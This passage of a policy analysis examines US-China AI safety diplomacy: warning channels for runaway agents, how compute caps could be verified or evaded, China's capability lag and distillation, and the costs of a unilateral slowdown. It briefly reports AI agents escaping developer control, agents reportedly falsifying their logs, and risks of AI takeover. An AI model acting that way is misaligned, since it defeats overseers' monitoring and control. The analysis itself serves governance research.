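A low threshold could swamp the channel with trivial reports, but a high one would be worse, because the developer cannot know on the first night which row of the table the incident belongs in. By the time the harm is serious, the warning has lost most of its value. A better rule would require a warning whenever an agent that its developer can't stop has reached a hospital, power grid, bank or other system on an agreed list, whatever it has done there so far.

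Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting. With existing institutions, the warning might pass through six handovers, from the developer to the provincial office, the CAC, a Chinese contact point, an American contact point, the US cybersecurity agency and the hospital. If the first handover takes the permitted four hours and the others take an hour each, the warning reaches the hospital after nine hours. Direct contact between technical staff, as Triolo suggests, would save much of that time.

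A presidential phone call would be excessive for an incident affecting one hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want the two leaders involved quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

The message's content matters as much as its speed. The Americans would want to know when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it was using and how to shut it out. They would also want proof that it was an accident, because a Chinese intelligence agency could hack an American hospital and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. An American agency could do the same in China. The developer's logs would help, but OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to falsify their logs, so logs are convincing only if the agent had no access to them.

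These suspicions give the developer and its government a reason to stay quiet, since an admission could bring sanctions and embarrassment. But silence is also dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the Ohio case, Beijing would be keeping its word if it sent a warning within hours, even with details missing. It would have broken its word if American investigators traced the agent to Chengdu a month later and found that the CAC had known since the first morning. If the developer had hidden the escape from the CAC as well, the failure would be one of Chinese enforcement.

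The record of earlier hotlines is not encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In both cases the Chinese side apparently used silence to show anger. An AI channel staffed by engineers might avoid this problem, particularly if both governments used it for minor incidents first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the mechanism would be easy to set up but doubts that the two sides would use it effectively. The plan does not yet include private companies, although they would usually know about an incident first.

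### How large a forbidden training run would be

A limit on capabilities would be much harder to check than a promise to report accidents, because a developer could break it without harming anyone outside the lab. Leicht and Singer point out that the industry has not settled what a pacing rule should measure. It could measure what models can do, how companies allocate their compute, or how they divide resources between serving customers and developing new systems.

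The simplest rule to check would be a cap on the compute in a single training run. Take 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls. An Nvidia H100, a chip that came out in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, which is about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The forbidden run therefore needs:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
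- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $140 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a cheat could choose among the following options.

| Chips | Duration | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |
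| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 42 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

A small secret laboratory would be useless for breaking a cap on compute, because its model would be obsolete years before it was finished. A violator would need tens of thousands of good chips in one place, or in a few places with fast connections, and this is the strongest reason to think that someone could check a cap. Better hardware would reduce the number of chips needed, though, from 30,000 to 12,000 for the same 96 days if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

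### Ways of checking

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Few companies can make advanced ones, so the makers' sales records, customs data and serial numbers would show roughly where they went. Outsiders have much poorer records of domestically made chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, and smuggled chips don't appear in any accurate record. If a country has a million H100s, even a 3 per cent error in the count would amount to 30,000 chips, the number needed for the forbidden run.

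Chips that a government has declared are easier to check. If it secretly uses 30,000 of its million declared chips for the run, each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 3 per cent chance of being one of these, so 76 checks give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This works only if examining a chip reveals what it has been used for, and most chips in use today keep no record that an inspector could trust.

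Frequent visits to data centres would also help. If inspectors came every 90 days, at least one visit would fall during a 96-day training run, but the chance of a visit during a 29-day run on 100,000 chips would be only about one in three. In Gan's model, a follower with equal compute takes 4.4 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, which implies that inspectors who took half a year to notice a violation would be too late.

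Once inside a data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving customers. The two look the same from outside the building, but the chips communicate differently. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a user's question by itself. A device that measures traffic between groups of chips could therefore detect training without reading any of the data. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because developers have learned to train across groups of chips that communicate less often. They also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing those answers, which resembles serving customers.

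Electricity use is the one sign that satellites and grid records can reveal without the host's permission. A new site that draws 42 megawatts needs a substation and heavy cooling, so it would be hard to hide in open country. On a large campus that already draws a gigawatt, the same load would add only about 4 per cent. Power use is a good way to find undeclared data centres, but it reveals little about what declared ones are doing.

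Inspectors need access to the companies' internal operations to do that. Leicht and Singer describe evaluators who could see internal models, logs, processes and communications, assess safety practices and investigate incidents. They could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The company would save the state of the model at, say, 1,000 points, and the evaluators would rerun ten randomly chosen stretches between those points and compare the results, using 1 per cent of the original run's computation. If the company had falsified a tenth of the record, the evaluators would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching it with ten checks.

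Evaluators could check many things that a chip count misses, including whether AI systems were designing their own successors. But both governments would find foreign evaluators harder to accept than any other check. American companies already accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models and would not want Chinese inspectors reading their logs, and Beijing would not want Americans inspecting DeepSeek. A compromise might let foreign evaluators run agreed tests on a company's own machines and take away only the results, but they would then need some assurance that they were testing the company's best model.

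Whistleblowers could supply part of that assurance. A training run on 30,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report a violation. An agreement could protect those who do and let inspectors interview staff in private. This protection would be less effective in China, where the state already restricts AI employees' travel and where reporting a government project to foreigners could lead to a long prison sentence.

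Some technical researchers would prefer to build the check into the hardware. The 2025 study of chip controls considers flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would place a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case to monitor the chip's use and block forbidden work. Each country would have to believe that the other had left no back door, and millions of existing chips have no such processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, combining this approach with separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It cautions that much of the technology has yet to be built or properly tested.

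Several fairly weak checks can be effective together. If three checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. That would be enough in the earlier payoff example, where a penalty of 2 required a chance of detection above 50 per cent. A company that cheated against its government's wishes would struggle to fool the grid operator, the inspectors and its own staff all at once. But a government that organised the cheating could control all three, so their failures would not be independent. Checks that work from outside its territory, such as satellite images and foreign sales records, therefore deserve particular weight.

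### What the checks would miss

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed cap over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many after two years. A developer could then reproduce it without breaking any rule, using 3,750 chips and about 5 megawatts for 96 days.

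A cap of 10²⁶ would not have covered Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed a simulated attack on a company network. Negotiators could lower the cap every year, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and smaller data centres under inspection. A cap on single runs would also miss recursive self-improvement done through thousands of small experiments.

Even inspectors who saw every chip in China would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at two-fifths of China's AI compute. To cover it, Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts would have to join the system, or cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report large jobs. The American rule of 16 November could incidentally help, since licences create records of where chips go. But Beijing is unlikely to base a joint agreement on records made to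 enforce American export controls, at least without similar information about American companies.

A country that stole a model would not need to train it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or could be sent abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The receiving country would show no unusual chip purchases or power use until it ran the model, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Distillation has a similar effect, though more slowly, because the expensive training has already happened in someone else's data centre. Chip inspectors can't detect either theft or distillation, so both sides would depend on how well each developer guarded its models.

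## What would happen if the United States slowed and China did not

Washington could slow its own companies without an agreement with Beijing. It would not need inspectors in Chinese data centres, but it would have no say over how fast Chinese developers went. The damage would depend on how far behind those developers are and how much of their progress comes from following American companies.

### How far behind China is

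Analysts usually measure China's lag by finding when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies built every frontier model in that period.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model, would be more useful for planning a slowdown. But forecasting it requires guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

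Epoch dates models by their public release. This probably understates the American lead, because the leading American companies tend to hold new models back longer than Chinese companies do. The ChinaTalk analysis of a US slowdown therefore adds about two months, which would make the real lead about nine months.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index. But the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates of the lag may differ because progress sped up in 2026, or because a few big American releases opened gaps that were wide in points but only a few weeks old.

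Some score comparisons make the race look almost tied. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that China had nearly closed the gap on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. Global Times, citing the same Stanford report as Fortune, puts the gap at 2.7 per cent. The best models score about 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer roughly 56 times in 100. But people who ask everyday questions may hardly notice that one model can work alone on difficult software for much longer than the other.

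In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models across benchmarks at 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By November, after new American releases and a change in method, the best American model scored 65 on another index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests, and nobody can convert them directly into months. Estimates in months agree more closely. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Seven months is a reasonable starting figure, though the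 real gap could easily be two or three months shorter or longer.

### How much China gains by following

An American slowdown would change the gap, so today's figure is only a starting point. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, distillation, stolen secrets, returning researchers and the help Chinese engineers get from using American models.

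ChinaTalk's author compares all this to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind and uses less energy. The calculation relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
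3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.
4. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measures.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same estimate in another form, that distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as quadrupling their chips. The two versions are consistent, because going from equal compute to a 16-fold advantage takes four doublings, which makes each doubling worth 3.25 months and a fourfold increase worth 6.5. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

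A ChinaTalk article suggests that China gains more than 6.5 months, because following has other benefits. American developers pay high prices for the newest training data and practice environments for their models. Suppliers often sell these more widely and far more cheaply a few months later, when companies that waited can buy them.

However, the match between the calculated gap and the measured one does not prove that distillation narrowed the gap, because better Chinese engineering could explain equally well why China is seven months behind and not 13. The Institute for Progress relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek to separate the two effects. In an experiment of this kind, a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples generated by the company's strongest model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But a small model that learns from a much better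 one has more to gain than a large model that is already near the frontier.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that synthetic data from frontier models gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. An article in War on the Rocks similarly attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, and considers Moonshot's work on agent swarms homegrown. These examples show that Chinese companies can innovate, but they don't show that those companies could keep up their present speed without American models to learn from.

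### Limits on development

According to ChinaTalk, limits on American development would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead. If that amount is 3.25 months, American companies could give up half their compute and lose only a quarter of the lead that compute produces. The table assumes that the limits last long enough to have their full effect and that distillation always recovers half of the gap.

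| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| 2 | 3.25 months | 1.6 months |

It is uncertain how much time a compute advantage is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years, whereas the Institute for Progress's figures imply about 11 months. A higher value would mean that the United States has a larger lead today, but also that it would lose more time whenever American companies gave up compute.

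Astral Codex Ten argues that safety regulation would affect the race too little to matter. That is plausible for tests and reporting, but much less so for the strictest forms of pacing. The AI Futures Project's draft rule leaves only about 5 per cent of compute for making models more capable. A company that had been using 60 per cent for that purpose would keep a twelfth of its research compute. By the same arithmetic, a 13-month lead from compute alone would eventually shrink to little more than one month.

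The AI Futures Project does not expect the United States to keep such limits until China catches up. It recommends speeding up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. It estimates that the United States could gain about a year at most by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Beijing's choice therefore matters much more for how long a slowdown could last than for whether the United States could begin one.

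### Delays in release

A government could instead make companies hold finished models for longer while testers examined them. The ChinaTalk piece does not count this as pacing, because development would continue inside the companies at the same speed. The delay might not reduce the real American lead at all, since Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to copy.

Suppose the real American lead is nine months and companies hold their models for two months before release, so the public sees a lead of seven months. A new rule then extends the wait to eight months. If Chinese progress did not depend on American releases at all, the real lead would stay at nine months, but the public would see a lead of only one. If it depended entirely on those releases, the extra six months would delay China by six months too, so the real lead would grow to 15 months and the public would still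 see seven. If half of it depended on them, the real lead would be 12 months and the public would see four.

A rule of this kind could therefore produce headlines about China catching up while the actual American lead was growing. It would also hurt American companies commercially, because customers would compare their older models with new Chinese ones. Some Chinese models are already cheaper. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. ChinaTalk predicts that American companies would lose some revenue, but probably not all of it to Chinese rivals.

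Delaying releases would do little about recursive self-improvement. A company that held back a dangerous model for eight months could spend those months using it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project has proposed allowing AI research only with models at least nine months old, which would address this directly by restricting how companies use models internally.

### A year at half speed

Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed for a year. In that year, American companies make the progress they would normally make in six months. If China keeps going at full speed, it makes 12 months of progress, and the lead falls to 7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less American work to copy, it makes nine months of progress, and the lead falls to four months.

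| Lead at the start | After a year, China at full speed | After a year, China at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China leads by 2 | US leads by 1 |
| 7 months | US leads by 1 | US leads by 4 |
| 9 months | US leads by 3 | US leads by 6 |

If the United States had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 14 months at full speed, or in 28 months at three-quarters speed.

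If the United States slowed its AI development to half speed, a plausible guess is that China would slow to three-quarters of its current speed. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. At the midpoint of that range, China would make six months of progress in 12, which is half its current speed. The three-quarters figure assumes that China's speed would fall linearly as American speed fell.

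The Institute for Progress's figures give almost the same result. If China would be 13 months behind without distillation, the year of slowdown would reduce that gap to 13 + 6 − 12 = 7 months. If distillation then closed half of it, the actual U.S. lead would be 3.5 months.

But China would not slow down immediately, because its developers could keep learning from American models already on the market and would run short of new material only gradually. A one-year slowdown would therefore probably leave the United States with a lead of one to four months. One month is within the error of the original measurement, so officials could not be sure that the United States was still ahead.

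### Chips

Chinese chip production is unlikely to grow enough within a year to invalidate the example. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. 80,000 Hours puts total American production at about 50 times China's, and reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

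China's limited chip production is a bigger problem than its chips' value for money. When Huawei's Ascend 910B appeared in 2022, it had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much, according to Epoch AI. If China could make enough such chips, it could make up for some of the difference in quality by using more of them, and its plentiful electricity would help it run them. But Qian points out that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

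American chips are a more immediate source of error. By the end of 2027 they will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours. If Washington could cut off all of it, China would be left with a third of its expected compute, a setback of about five months at 3.25 months per doubling. That is almost as much as the six months the United States would lose in the worked example if China kept going at full speed. In practice, Washington can stop rentals and future sales but cannot take back chips already in China. Large new sales would have the opposite effect, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that they could let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

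The longer the United States slowed down alone, the less it could rely on estimates made while China was short of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production.

### New ideas

Better algorithms could also change this estimate, because they let a developer do more with the same compute. If Chinese researchers found many algorithms that American companies didn't know about, China might keep developing AI at full speed or even faster. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because developers need compute to test ideas, so the side with more chips can find more improvements. ChinaTalk cites the same argument from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and adds that American companies also pick up Chinese innovations.

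Ideas also spread without distillation. Epoch AI describes researchers who gossip, change jobs or work out from public information how a rival did something. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade others to invest in it. So if American companies made fewer discoveries, Chinese companies would have fewer to imitate.

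But copying may be holding some Chinese companies back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he said copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. A company that followed his advice might progress more slowly for a year or two, but it would then depend less on American models. A long American slowdown would push other Chinese companies away from copying too.

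Recent American measures partly test how much China depends on copying. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects some distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to nine months. A wider gap would support the idea that Chinese progress depends on American models, but Washington restricted chip rentals at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because of a chip shortage. It will be hard to tell how much of any delay comes from each cause.

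ChinaTalk also argues that hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. It works well for math problems whose answer is a single number. But when a customer uses a model to write software, the model's actions and code remain visible, and a Chinese developer can run the code to check it, then train on what works.

### Theft and self-improvement

Theft could eliminate the lead however fast American companies went. The AI Futures Project says these companies are far from secure against government hackers, so racing to superhuman AI could give China the same system almost immediately. A slowdown might leave a larger lead if companies used it to improve their security. For example, a seven-month lead with a 50 per cent chance of theft averages 3.5 months, while a four-month lead with a 10 per cent chance averages 3.6.

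The worked example also assumes that every month of progress is equally valuable, which recursive self-improvement could make badly wrong. Suppose AI systems become able to make research five times as fast. A country that has such systems four months before its rival will make 20 months' worth of progress, at today's speed, before the rival has them too. A country with a one-month lead will make five months' worth. If a slowdown had put the United States one month behind, China would get those five months instead.

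Anthropic expects AI self-improvement to favour the country with more compute, because AI researchers still need chips to run their experiments. China would therefore be less likely to be able to turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. But most of the work in AI research is writing software, and ChinaTalk finds that this is also the skill in which Chinese models are closest to American ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) explains that a developer can use distillation to target specific skills by choosing what to ask a stronger model and how often, so Chinese companies could concentrate on software. The average American lead of seven months may therefore overstate the lead in the skill that matters most for self-improvement.

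The AI Futures Project most wants to slow down around this threshold, because it considers the later stages of self-improvement the most dangerous. The United States would then use up its lead when a month was most valuable to both sides. It would also need good information about Chinese companies' unreleased models to know when to speed up again.

### The cost of each mistake

Washington can err by signing an agreement that Beijing then breaks, or by ruling out one that Beijing would have kept.

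The harm from wrongly trusting China depends mainly on the size of the American lead and how quickly the United States discovers the cheating. Suppose both countries agree to stop developing advanced AI, but China secretly continues at half speed. If the United States finds out after six months, China has gained three months on it. The United States is still four months ahead if it started with a seven-month lead, but one month behind if it started with a two-month lead. If it takes 18 months to find out, China has gained nine months and is ahead in both cases.

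The harm from wrongly ruling out an agreement depends more on how dangerous the technology is. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a 75 per cent chance that AI systems irreversibly take over if self-improvement proceeds at full speed, and about 40 per cent if the United States regulates it while staying ahead of China. Suppose a lasting agreement would reduce the risk to 20 per cent. Ruling it out would then add 20 percentage points of risk if the United States slowed down alone, and 55 if it raced. But if the risk at full speed were 3 per cent, ruling out an agreement could add at most 3 points.

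Let *T* be the harm from signing an agreement that Beijing would break, *R* the harm from refusing one that it would keep, and *q* the probability that Beijing would comply. Signing is the better choice when *qR* is greater than (1 − *q*)*T*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *T*/(*T* + *R*). The values of *T* and *R* below are illustrative.

| Situation | *T* | *R* | Chance of compliance needed |
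|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead, low danger | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Small lead, low danger | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Large lead, high danger | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Small lead, high danger | 8 | 12 | 40% |

*R* is higher when the United States has a small lead because it then has less room to slow down on its own. In that case, an agreement may be the only way to get enough time for safety work.

With these numbers, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should sign even if Beijing is more likely to cheat than to comply, while someone who sees little danger should sign only if fairly confident that Beijing will comply. This helps explain why people who agree about China's record can disagree about what to do. However, someone who fears AI may also think it will determine who wins wars, which would make a Chinese lead worse. Raising *T* from 8 to 12 in the last row to reflect this would raise the required chance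 of compliance from 40 to 50 per cent.

Better verification has the opposite effect. If faster detection cut *T* from 8 to 4 in that row, a 25 per cent chance of compliance would be enough.

If the United States slowed down alone before negotiating, it would lose some of its lead over China. After a year at half speed, a seven-month lead might shrink to four months, or even one, leaving Washington less time to discover cheating on a later agreement and recover. The AI Futures Project still sees a diplomatic reason to go first, since Beijing might follow with limits of its own. If Washington waited for a promise before slowing down at all, it would never find out whether Beijing would have followed without one.
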